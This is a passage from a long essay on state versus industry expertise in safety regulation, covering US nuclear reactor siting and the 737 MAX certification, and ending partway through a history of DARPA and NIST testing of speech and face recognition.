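Other industries had learned about safety from their accidents, but Teller thought that a reactor accident could endanger a whole city. There was also very little experience to learn from, and McCullough, Mills and Teller noted in a later paper that there had been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences. The committee therefore asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and show how the design would prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse plausible accident, and if they succeeded, they rejected the analysis as inadequate. The first engineer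 on the committee objected that safeguards should come from experience, not theory, and resigned after one meeting, citing the pressure of other duties.

In 1950 the AEC added a second committee, with members from science and industry, to advise on where to put reactors. In 1953 it merged the two committees into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose members were part-time consultants. C. Rogers McCullough of Monsanto chaired the new committee for several years, so someone from industry led the state's main group of reactor safety experts from early on.

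By 1948, according to Mazuzan and Walker, Teller's committee had a rule of thumb for how much empty land a reactor needed around it:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius of the exclusion area in miles, and P is the reactor's thermal power (the heat it produces) in kilowatts, which is about three times its electrical output. The committee assumed that the reactor had no containment building and that half of its fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, escaped in a cloud. With weather and evacuation time taken into account, a person at the edge of the area would receive a whole-body dose of 300 roentgens, which can be fatal.

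The square root follows if the dose is proportional to the stock of fission products, which grows in proportion to power, and falls with the square of the distance. The square of the radius must then grow in proportion to the power to keep the dose at the boundary constant.

For a small reactor of 30,000 kW, the square root of the power is about 173, so the radius is 1.7 miles. For a large modern reactor of 3,000,000 kW, the square root is about 1,732, so the radius is 17.3 miles. The area grows in proportion to the power, from about 9 square miles to about 940, which is nearly the land area of Rhode Island.

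The government could find that much land in the deserts of Idaho and Washington, but electricity companies could not. They also wanted to build close to their customers to save on transmission lines.

### Why containment replaced distance

Engineers at General Electric found the solution. In the early 1950s the AEC was building a submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Albany, Troy and Schenectady. The company's designers put it inside a large steel shell that could hold radioactive material after an accident. The AEC's Argonne laboratory near Chicago soon enclosed a research reactor in a gastight concrete building, and the Shippingport reactor had containment too. The state paid for all three reactors, but company employees set the precedent for containment.

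The AEC now had to decide how much closer to people a reactor could be if it had a good containment building, and at first it judged each site separately. This became awkward in 1958 with a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota. The applicant's accident analysis estimated that someone who stayed at the site boundary for eight hours would receive a thyroid dose of 4,800 rems, a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm. The AEC's staff and the Safeguards Committee thought this was much too high. They approved the site anyway, with conditions on leakage and extra land, and the commissioners asked what standard they had applied.

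Clifford Beck, who led the AEC's hazards staff, published a list of siting factors in 1959. It included an exclusion distance of at least a quarter of a mile, and half to three-quarters of a mile for large reactors. Companies objected that the numbers were too rigid and the wording too vague. A Commonwealth Edison executive asked whether his company's Dresden reactor in Illinois counted as "large", since it was large that year but would soon look small. The AEC withdrew the list, and Congress then pressed it for something better after AEC staff turned down a site at Jamestown, New York.

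The rule that took effect in 1962 replaced the single formula with a calculation in several steps:

1. Assume the worst accident that the regulators consider credible. In a water-cooled reactor, a large pipe breaks, the cooling water escapes as steam and the fuel melts, but the containment building holds.
2. Assume that all the noble gases, half of the halogens (the group that includes iodine) and 1% of the solids escape into the building. Together these make up nearly 16% of the fission products.
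3. Assume that the building leaks 0.1% of its contents a day.
4. Find the distance at which a person would receive 25 rems over the whole body, or 300 rems to the thyroid, in the first two hours. This is the edge of the exclusion area.
5. Find the distance at which a person would receive the same dose over the whole accident. This is the edge of a "low population zone". The nearest town of more than 25,000 people must be at least a third further away than this.

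The leak rate accounts for most of the difference. At 0.1% a day, about one part in 12,000 of the building's contents escapes in two hours, whereas Teller's committee had assumed that half of everything in the reactor went straight into the air. The table compares the results for three early reactors, using the radii Mazuzan and Walker give for the 1962 method and for the actual sites.

| Reactor | Thermal power | Radius by the 1948 formula | Radius by the 1962 method | Actual radius |
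|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden | 630 MW | 7.9 miles | 0.5 miles | 0.5 miles |
| Indian Point | 585 MW | 7.6 miles | 0.48 miles | 0.3 miles |
| Elk River | 58 MW | 2.4 miles | 0.22 miles | 0.23 miles |

Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, fell short of the new distance, but the AEC accepted its double containment as compensation. The rule closely matched the other sites because Beck's staff wanted it to express what the AEC had already been doing.

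Some of the limits had a weaker basis than they appeared to. The whole-body limit came from a national committee's advice on once-in-a-lifetime emergency doses for radiation workers, but the thyroid limit had no such source. J. A. Swartout of the Oak Ridge laboratory argued that 150 rems was the most the AEC could justify, and the AEC's own director of biology and medicine told the Safeguards Committee that no accepted figure existed. The AEC kept the thyroid limit at 300 rems. The Safeguards Committee had wanted to avoid fixed numbers because, as McCullough put it, people might give them "a sanctity beyond their value". It agreed only after Beck turned his rule into a guide.

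Industry strongly influenced the final text. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, had a group from General Electric, Westinghouse and several other firms rewrite the AEC's draft. Mazuzan and Walker compared the versions and found that the AEC had copied whole sections of the group's version verbatim. State expertise did not keep companies out of the drafting. But the AEC rejected the Forum's request to drop the minimum distance from towns, and Beck's basic method survived. Because his staff had done their own calculations, they could decide which of the industry's changes to accept.

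### The pressure vessel

The AEC could use a code that ASME, a private body, had written for the steel vessel that holds a reactor's core. ASME set up a committee in 1911, after many boiler explosions and a confusing mix of state and city laws, and adopted its first boiler and pressure-vessel code in 1915. Most states and cities then wrote the code into law.

A reactor vessel is in many ways an unusually demanding boiler. ASME formed a special committee on reactor vessels in 1955, and by 1963 its code had a new section for them. The AEC's general manager told Congress he hoped for similar codes for other reactor equipment. After more than 150 years of building boilers, engineers had plenty of knowledge to put into a code, little of it from weapons programmes. Nobody had comparable experience of what happens around a reactor after its fuel melts, and state expertise mattered most on questions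 like this, which no industry had yet had time to learn about.

### An interested expert

The most serious objection to relying on state experts is that the state may want a particular answer. The 1954 Act required the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. Members of Congress had considered creating separate agencies for the two jobs, but both would have had to recruit from the same small pool of qualified people. In 1955 Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

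The AEC's organisation made this worse. Harold Price, the lawyer who set up its licensing division, planned only a small technical staff, competent enough "to understand what the people outside are saying". He intended to rely on the divisions developing reactors for difficult technical questions. A separate hazards staff soon joined him, but in the early years a regulator who doubted a reactor's safety might have had to ask its supporters for advice.

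The AEC could also overrule its advisers. In 1956 the Safeguards Committee said it did not have enough information to be confident about a fast breeder reactor that a group of companies wanted to build at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway. Congress responded a year later by requiring the committee to review every reactor application, in the same law that limited the industry's liability for accidents.

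The same thing happened with fallout from weapons tests. The AEC had estimated that fallout stayed in the stratosphere for about seven years, which would leave plenty of time for its radioactivity to decay. A Defense Department official told Congress in a classified letter that it was closer to two years. Libby recalculated from the department's data and got four. One part of the state had corrected another, but the public found out only when Senator Clinton Anderson released the letters in March 1959.

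### The emergency-cooling hearings

The conflict reached a crisis over emergency cooling. When a reactor shuts down, the chain reaction stops, but the fission products keep producing heat. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency systems have to flood the core quickly or the fuel will melt. The 1962 rule had assumed that the containment building would survive such a meltdown. By the late 1960s, reactors were so much bigger that experts doubted this, and safety came to depend on the emergency cooling working.

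The AEC was planning a reactor in Idaho called LOFT, for Loss of Fluid Test, to simulate such accidents. According to a history booklet by the NRC, today's US nuclear regulator, LOFT's design and construction raised questions about whether emergency cooling was adequate, and these led to the hearings. Small-scale experiments in Idaho had added to the worry, because much of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the model core. In 1971 the AEC issued interim requirements, which critics promptly challenged.

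The public hearings ran from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973, with about six months of sessions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded by academics in Massachusetts, led the technical case against the AEC's requirements. Much of its best material came from the AEC's laboratories and staff. Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge specialist in how fuel behaves in accidents, testified to his doubts and named colleagues who shared them. Alvin Weinberg, the laboratory's director, had told the Senate in 1945 that atomic power could "cure as well as kill". He now wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations unchecked by any full-scale experiment.

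The AEC tightened the requirements at the end of 1973. Among other changes, it lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel during an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

Critics concluded from the hearings that the AEC had kept its own experts' doubts quiet because it wanted reactors built. Defenders of state expertise can point out that the government had paid those experts and bought the equipment they used. A manufacturer's engineers might have had the same doubts, but outsiders would have had much more trouble finding out about them. Both points seem right. The state had the knowledge to find the problem, but the problem became public because outsiders had the right to question witnesses.

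In *Chain Reaction* (1991), the historian Brian Balogh places the episode in a longer history. In his account, officials and the scientists around them created much of the early demand for nuclear power, before electricity companies were keen on it. They settled their disagreements in private for as long as they could. As more disciplines and agencies became involved, the arguments became public, and opponents of nuclear power could quote one government expert against another. On this view, disagreement among state experts was normal, and 1972 was unusual because the public could see it.

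Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The Energy Reorganization Act created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and gave the AEC's research and weapons work to a different agency (Walker and Wellock 2024, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024*). The split came partly because the hearings had damaged the AEC's reputation and partly because President Nixon, after the oil embargo of 1973, wanted an agency that would license reactors faster. The regulator no longer had to promote nuclear power, but most of the national laboratories were now under a different agency from the people who had to judge reactor designs.

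### The first IAEA reactor codes

American rules influenced other countries before international rules existed. When the AEC published its siting guide for comment in 1961, replies came from France and Japan. The Japanese industry worried that the distances in the guide would rule out too many sites in a country with little spare land. The AEC added a note that the guide reflected American conditions.

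President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, as an agency to hold and distribute nuclear material for peaceful use. It opened in 1957 but did not begin a full programme of reactor safety codes until 1974. That September its Director General set up a Senior Advisory Group, which chose five subjects: government organisation, siting, design, operation and quality assurance.

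Two or three experts from member states usually wrote the first draft of each document with IAEA staff. A technical review committee of national experts revised it, and all member states could comment, much as they do now. The experts came from both sides of the Cold War, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada and West Germany. They drew on their countries' existing rules and practices, and on unpublished material such as governments' answers to questionnaires. The IAEA published the five codes in 1978 and had added about 55 detailed guides by the mid-1980s.

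The drafters therefore had to compare national rules and agree on what those rules had in common, rather than work out reactor safety from first principles as Teller's committee had. An official who had spent ten years applying such rules was well prepared for this, even without having designed a reactor. But the American rules already contained a good deal that had come from companies, including General Electric's steel shell and the Atomic Industrial Forum's paragraphs.

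The Soviet Union had no private reactor companies to resist safety standards. The state designed the reactors, built them and judged their safety, so its experts had as much design know-how as anyone. But the IAEA's codes were only advisory, and taking part in the programme did not lead the Soviet Union to build full containment around the reactors at Chernobyl, one of which exploded in 1986.

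## Since 1958: what regulators kept as know-how moved to manufacturers

Know-how that began in the state helps government nominees judge a draft only if the state kept it. American aviation offers little evidence that it did. From 1958 the FAA had to approve every new airliner design, but it never employed enough engineers to check a whole airliner, so it relied on engineers who worked for the manufacturers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's licensing work after the 1974 split, has kept much more ability than the FAA to do its own checking.

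### From individual designees to company units

A new airliner needs a type certificate, the FAA's confirmation that the design meets its safety rules. Certification requires many separate findings, for example that an engine will survive sucking in a bird. The FAA lets a manufacturer's own engineers make some of these findings on its behalf, a practice called delegation. *Watching the Watchmaker*, by the sociologist Downer (2009), traces delegation to the 1920s, when Congress first authorised it.

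For decades the FAA delegated mainly to individuals, in roughly these steps:

1. The manufacturer nominated one of its engineers, usually someone with 15 to 20 years' experience.
2. The FAA reviewed the engineer's record and appointed the engineer as a Designated Engineering Representative, or designee.
3. The FAA wrote the rules, designed the tests and kept the most critical findings for its own staff.
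4. The designee supervised the other tests and calculations and judged whether the results met the rules, while still drawing a salary from the manufacturer.
5. The FAA made the final decision on the certificate.

By the late 1980s the FAA was delegating work it had meant to keep. An internal review in 1989 found that its staff had delegated practically all the certification of the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because they didn't know the system well enough to contribute to the tests. Between 1980 and 1992 the number of designees under the FAA's two main branches rose by 330%, while its certification staff grew by 31%, which took the ratio from about three designees per staff member to eleven. Congress's auditors estimated in 1993 that designees did 90 to 95% of the regulatory work.

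The FAA tried to rebuild some expertise by hiring senior specialists in subjects such as advanced materials and engine dynamics. According to Downer, it identified 23 fields in which it needed a specialist and filled eight posts.

In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which delegates to a unit inside a company instead of to named individuals. The company chose the unit's members and managed them under an FAA-approved manual. The FAA audited the unit and could choose to make any finding itself. Boeing has had such a unit since 2009. Engineers in it were supposed to try to settle any doubts within the company before going to the FAA.

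### Judging the engineers instead of the aeroplane

Downer thinks more staff would not have solved the FAA's problem, and he uses the bird test to explain why. Testers fire birds from a cannon into a running engine. The birds must hit the engine at its most vulnerable point, but engineers have to work out where that is, and it depends on the shape of the fan blades. The speed is also disputed. The FAA requires 200 knots, and some critics want 250, the speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that a faster bird makes the test easier, because at 200 knots the blade is likely to take the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The pilots' association doubts that anyone has proved this.

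An airliner involves too many choices like these for a rulebook to settle them all in advance. Certification therefore depends on judgement, which depends on tacit knowledge that engineers gain by working on the design. FAA staff would lack that knowledge even if the agency had unlimited money. The engineers who have it work for the manufacturer, so the public has reason to distrust them. Downer argues that the FAA, unable to answer the technical question, answers a social one instead by judging which of these engineers are competent and honest enough to rely on. He calls this "second-order" regulation.

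Official reviews have generally defended the system on the grounds that manufacturers also want safe aircraft. After a string of accidents to the DC-10 in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, and its maker, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible up to a point, but a manufacturer may risk the whole company on a new model, and an engineer who helped to build a system is unlikely to be its most impartial judge.

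If he is right, a state that stops building a technology loses the ability to judge it directly, however much it knew at the start. But the barrier may be lower than he suggests. In his example, the FAA had a technical reason for choosing 200 knots and could defend it to the pilots. Picking good engineers also takes technical knowledge, because a regulator who can't follow their work can judge them by little except their reputation. And having eight specialists for 23 fields looks like a hiring problem as much as a philosophical one. The best evidence against him came ten years later, from an inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX.

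### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

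MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor was faulty. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its Democratic staff, describes how the Lion Air pilots counteracted the software more than 20 times before they lost control.

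The FAA invited specialists from NASA and nine other aviation authorities to join some of its own staff in reviewing how it had certified the system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had known about MCAS but had not known enough about it. Boeing may have briefed some FAA staff, but its certification documents did not make clear which signals the software used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds, where it was much more aggressive, but did not update the certification plans to describe the change.

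The FAA at first kept the review of safety documents related to MCAS for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. The FAA received Boeing's analysis of what might go wrong as a summary, too late to affect the design. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The FAA's Boeing office had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's authorised unit had about 1,500 people, or roughly 33 for each person in the FAA office. The FAA office covered five families of airliner with two technical staff on each, and some of those staff were new to the work.

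### Missing expertise and missing information

Some of the FAA's mistakes came from gaps in its own knowledge. Boeing assumed that if MCAS went wrong, a pilot would need one second to notice and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. A pilot who took eight seconds would have twice as much to correct. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not find any study that supported the figure, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times. The FAA had very few specialists in how people interact with machines who could have questioned it.

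Another calculation made MCAS look more reliable than it was. Boeing had to show that a failure it classed as "hazardous" had a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 was then enough:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

Without the extra 1-in-1,000 factor, Boeing would have had to show that the system was a thousand times more reliable. The reviewers thought the figure was meant for choosing test flights and did not belong in this calculation. A government engineer who knew the guidance well could have objected without having designed a flight-control system.

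Other failures had little to do with the FAA's expertise. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. In January 2021 Boeing admitted to the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

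Even excellent engineers can't assess test results that nobody has disclosed. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the House investigation, also accused Boeing of concealing a faulty warning for more than a year. On more than 80% of MAX aircraft, the warning did not tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed.

The scattered paperwork is harder to classify. The reviewers found descriptions of MCAS spread across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and different FAA groups had seen different parts. A larger and more experienced staff might have connected them, though the Joint Authorities Technical Review team spent two weeks on Boeing's records and still found it difficult to tell whether MCAS fully met the rules.

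The joint review judged that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, which is its most important finding for Downer's argument. The reviewers believed that if FAA engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's main control over the nose. The review team had not built MCAS and reached this view after about four weeks of meetings, which suggests that outsiders can assess the technology itself, not just the people who made it. Downer could fairly reply that the team already knew which system had failed, while the FAA's 24 engineers had to decide where to look in a whole aircraft.

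But relying on trusted engineers did not work well either. The reviewers found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the engineers who made findings for the FAA. The FAA may have been right to trust those engineers, but it had little control over their managers. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down anything new that pilots might need to practise, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training.

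The state had more expertise than the FAA had used. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA formed a board of independent safety, systems and flight-test experts, including people from NASA and the Air Force, to examine Boeing's redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). But Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

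### Delegation after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve the engineers whom a large manufacturer chooses for its unit and assign them advisers from the FAA's own staff. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating findings on critical design features.

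The law also raised the penalties for putting undue pressure on a unit's engineers. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included such allegations. That was a weak deterrent for a company that sells airliners for tens of millions of dollars each.

In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made interference less likely, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against engineers who raised concerns. The FAA still renewed Boeing's authorisation in May 2025 for three years.

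The FAA has been more cautious about the final certificate that each new aircraft needs before delivery. It stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with FAA inspectors and Boeing staff alternating weeks.

The Department of Transportation OIG still lists as open an important recommendation to update the FAA's Changed Product Rule. The rule lets a manufacturer certify parts of a modified aircraft under older regulations, so the MAX had to meet a mixture of standards, some dating from 1967. The OIG lists one other of its 14 recommendations as open.

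The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed engaged. It noted that only one passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than ten years, a period when the FAA delegated heavily.

### How the nuclear regulator checks a vendor

Nuclear regulators have less experience to learn from than aviation regulators. Downer (2016) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that this is why engineers can know how reliable an airliner is but not how reliable a reactor is. Airlines make millions of flights in similar aircraft, so faults show up and manufacturers correct them. Reactors are fewer and more varied, and serious accidents are rare. Nuclear regulators therefore have to depend more on experiments and calculations, which require funding and expertise.

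When Congress created the NRC, it required the agency to have an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. The office pays for work at universities and at the national laboratories, which now belong to the Department of Energy. Sandia National Laboratories maintains MELCOR, a program that simulates how a reactor core melts and where the radioactive material goes. Idaho's laboratory developed RELAP5, which simulates the flow of water and steam after a pipe breaks. The NRC has since combined the functions of several older programs into one called TRACE.

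These tools let the NRC carry out a confirmatory analysis, meaning its own calculation or test to check what a company has submitted. A good example is its review of the AP600, a reactor that Westinghouse designed in the 1990s. Most reactors of the time used pumps to force emergency water into the core. The AP600 relied largely on gravity and natural circulation, which push water much less strongly, so a small error in a calculation could matter a great deal. The review went roughly as follows:

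1. Westinghouse submitted its calculations and the results of its own experiments in Italy and at Oregon State University.
2. NRC staff and contractors built a separate model of the reactor in RELAP5.
3. The NRC paid for more experiments at a large test rig in Japan, which engineers modified to resemble the AP600. The rig had the reactor's full height but only about a thirtieth of its volume, and used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel.
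4. Analysts simulated the same experiments in RELAP5 and compared the predictions with the measured pressures, flows and water levels. Where the two differed, they looked for the fault in the model.
5. They then simulated accidents in the full-size reactor and compared the results with Westinghouse's, chiefly to see whether water would keep covering the core.
6. The NRC put its remaining questions to Westinghouse, which had to answer them before it could get approval.

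The NRC certified Westinghouse's AP600 design in December 1999. It could not have built the reactor, but it had checked for itself how the cooling would work. The check was not fully independent, because both sides used the rig at Oregon State and the NRC's model relied on Westinghouse's design data. If Westinghouse had left out a valve or given the wrong pipe diameter, the NRC's model might have contained the same error.

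Research can also show that a rule is too strict. The LOFT reactor in Idaho, which the AEC had planned in the 1960s, ran its first nuclear loss-of-coolant test in December 1978. The emergency cooling worked, and the fuel stayed much cooler than the cautious licensing calculations had predicted. In 1988, after years of such experiments, the NRC let companies use more realistic calculations if they accounted for the uncertainty. Without its own evidence, the NRC would have found it harder to judge whether the industry's request for looser rules was reasonable.

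The NRC had fewer than 3,000 staff in 2025, and it spends much less on research than it did in the early 1980s, when the government was still running large experiments such as LOFT. The companies it regulates fund most of its budget through fees. Boeing likewise pays the engineers who make findings for the FAA, but a reactor company cannot choose, promote or reassign the NRC's analysts.

### The 2025 order

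In May 2025 President Trump signed an order to reform the NRC. It set an 18-month limit for decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors, and gave the agency until November 2026 to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations. It called for staff cuts, though it allowed some functions to grow. It also told the NRC to shrink the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert group that had doubted the Lagoona Beach reactor in 1956, to the legal minimum. In June Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

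Supporters of the order say the NRC has become so cautious that it prevents the construction of reactors that would be safer and cleaner than the alternatives. The order noted that 133 reactors authorised in the United States between 1954 and 1978 were later completed, while only two authorised since then had entered commercial operation. High construction costs and weak demand explain much of that decline, but slow reviews add to the cost. Supporters can also argue that a regulator has little need to repeat every calculation for a familiar design, and that fixed deadlines would make it concentrate on new risks.

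The order also told the NRC to reconsider two principles of radiation protection. One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. The other is that operators should keep doses as low as they reasonably can. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, object that nobody has offered a well-researched replacement for either. They also argue that the order makes the NRC less independent, and that technology companies' demand for electricity is putting pressure on regulators to approve new designs too quickly. Their publisher, the AI Now Institute, often criticizes those companies, but that does not weaken the argument about independence.

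The NRC's ability to check vendors may depend more on whether it keeps its analysts than on the deadlines. An 18-month review can still include a confirmatory analysis if the agency already has the software and people who know how to use it. If experienced analysts leave, a later government could restore the budget within a year, but new staff would need much longer to learn which of the software's predictions to distrust. The final rules are not due until November 2026, so it is too early to say how much the order will reduce this ability.

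### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Companies have also developed expertise in nuclear safety that the NRC did not have. In March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow of emergency water, and about half the core melted. Something similar had happened eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, without serious damage, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island's operators.

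The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta that December. INPO collects reports of mishaps and circulates the lessons. About every two years, it also sends a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to inspect and grade each plant. Company heads hear the grades at a private meeting in front of their peers, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. INPO looks mainly at how well people run a plant, which is hard to capture in a regulation.

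An accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a reason to care about the others' standards. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, recently described the largest AI firms similarly, as "hostages of one another", and recommended that they learn from the nuclear industry. The article's claim that the nuclear industry "managed to self-regulate" omits the NRC, which licensed the plants throughout and kept its own inspectors at each one.

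The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why that mattered. INPO understood the plant's problems well and criticised it repeatedly during the 1980s, but little changed. In March 1987 the regulator, the NRC, shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter about the owner's management, and several senior executives left.

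INPO was private, but much of its expertise came from the state. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral and the first commander of the *Nautilus*, the Navy's first nuclear submarine. Other former officers brought the Navy's habits of training and inspection to the companies' plants.

### Upkeep and origin

The 737 MAX shows that a regulator may not use expertise even when it began in the state. NASA, which grew out of the state's own aeronautical laboratories, had evidence that airline pilots react more slowly than the FAA's guidance assumed. The FAA was part of the same government but did not use that evidence. The NRC is also separate from the laboratories it depends on, but it has a research office with the job and the budget to commission their work. A state therefore has to keep its experts working and also make sure that their findings reach regulators.

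The nuclear regulator still benefited from the fact that nuclear expertise began in the state. Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Sandia all began with nuclear weapons, and the government would have kept paying for them even if nobody had built a civilian reactor. The NRC could therefore commission work from them instead of creating its own laboratories. But this would have helped little if Congress had not given the NRC a research office in 1974, or if that office had stopped training people to run the calculations.

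A nominee's recent work therefore matters more to an expert standards committee than the country's history with the technology. Someone who had worked on the AP600 review could tell colleagues what happened when the NRC tested the vendor's claims. An FAA engineer who had seen only Boeing's summary of MCAS's hazards could have told them much less, even though American government laboratories had been testing aircraft for a century.

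## AI since 1956: how public research led to know-how held by companies

Companies now hold most of the know-how behind frontier AI, but for more than thirty years the US Defense Department paid for most American AI research. Its officials chose projects and signed contracts but rarely did the research themselves. Universities and private contractors employed the scientists. The government therefore gained less design know-how than one might expect from its spending, although it became very good at some kinds of testing.

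### Who did the government's AI research

AI research began with private support. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, traces the field to papers on computer chess that Claude Shannon wrote in 1950 at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. Shannon, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and two young academics, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, then planned the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that historians usually treat as the beginning of AI. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, and companies paid for their own researchers. IBM soon lost interest, and in about 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI.

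The US Air Force paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. In 1962 the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, opened a computing office. It turned a few small AI projects into large ones at MIT, Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon), Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute. For the first ten to fifteen years, researchers could mostly follow their own interests. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

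Federal money made up the vast majority of American universities' funds for computing research, according to the National Research Council, and it paid for students' training as well as for technology. When a contract ended, the researchers stayed at the university or contractor, much as General Electric had kept the reactor engineers at Hanford. Some of them later took what they knew into business. James and Janet Baker worked on speech recognition as doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon, a main contractor for DARPA's speech programme. They joined IBM in 1975 and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997 the company began selling a program that could take dictation at a natural pace.

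### Testing speech recognition

DARPA learned about testing from a failed programme to build a computer that could understand continuous speech. The five-year, $15 million programme began in 1971. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to meeting its goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, so researchers and officials disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded, and DARPA ended it.

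When DARPA returned to speech on a large scale in 1984, it agreed the rules of the tests with the researchers in advance. It ran annual evaluations with the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. This was the same bureau whose engineers had developed a radio landing beam around 1930. Researchers now call this kind of evaluation a shared task, and it works roughly like this:

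1. The organisers record people speaking and release some of the recordings, with correct transcripts, for every team to train on.
2. They keep other recordings hidden, so that no team can adjust its system to suit them.
3. Each team runs its system on the hidden recordings and submits the transcripts.
4. The organisers score all the transcripts by the same rule and compare the results.

The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate:

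word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If a speaker reads 200 words and a system gets 12 wrong, misses 5 and adds 3, its word error rate is 20 ÷ 200, or 10%.

AT&T, Cambridge University and a French laboratory called LIMSI took part in the annual tests alongside DARPA's contractors. Everyone could see which methods worked, so the best ones spread quickly and soon appeared in products. Critics thought the tests also narrowed the range of research, because a team scored every year had little reason to try an idea that might do badly for several years.

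The organisers' own work was to choose realistic recordings, keep them secret and decide what counted as a mistake.

### Testing face recognition

NIST has taken this method furthest in face recognition. Its tests are meant to help government agencies decide where and how to use the technology, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. For a major test in 2006, NIST used photographs that developers had never seen and provided the software environment. Today, developers submit their programs and NIST runs them.

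According to NIST, these programs can make false positives, which match photographs of two different people, and false negatives, which miss a match between two photographs of the same person. A developer can reduce either error by accepting more of the other, so a fair comparison of programs has to hold the rate of one error steady and measure the rate of the other.

Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes results from March 2026 for programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. NIST set the false-positive rate at one in a million pairs of different people. At that setting, the program from the company Iris ID missed 1.08% of true matches in a test on border photographs and ranked 112th out of more than 350.

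That setting would be much too loose for a police search. Comparing one face with 12 million others would produce, on average,

12,000,000 × 0.000001 = 12

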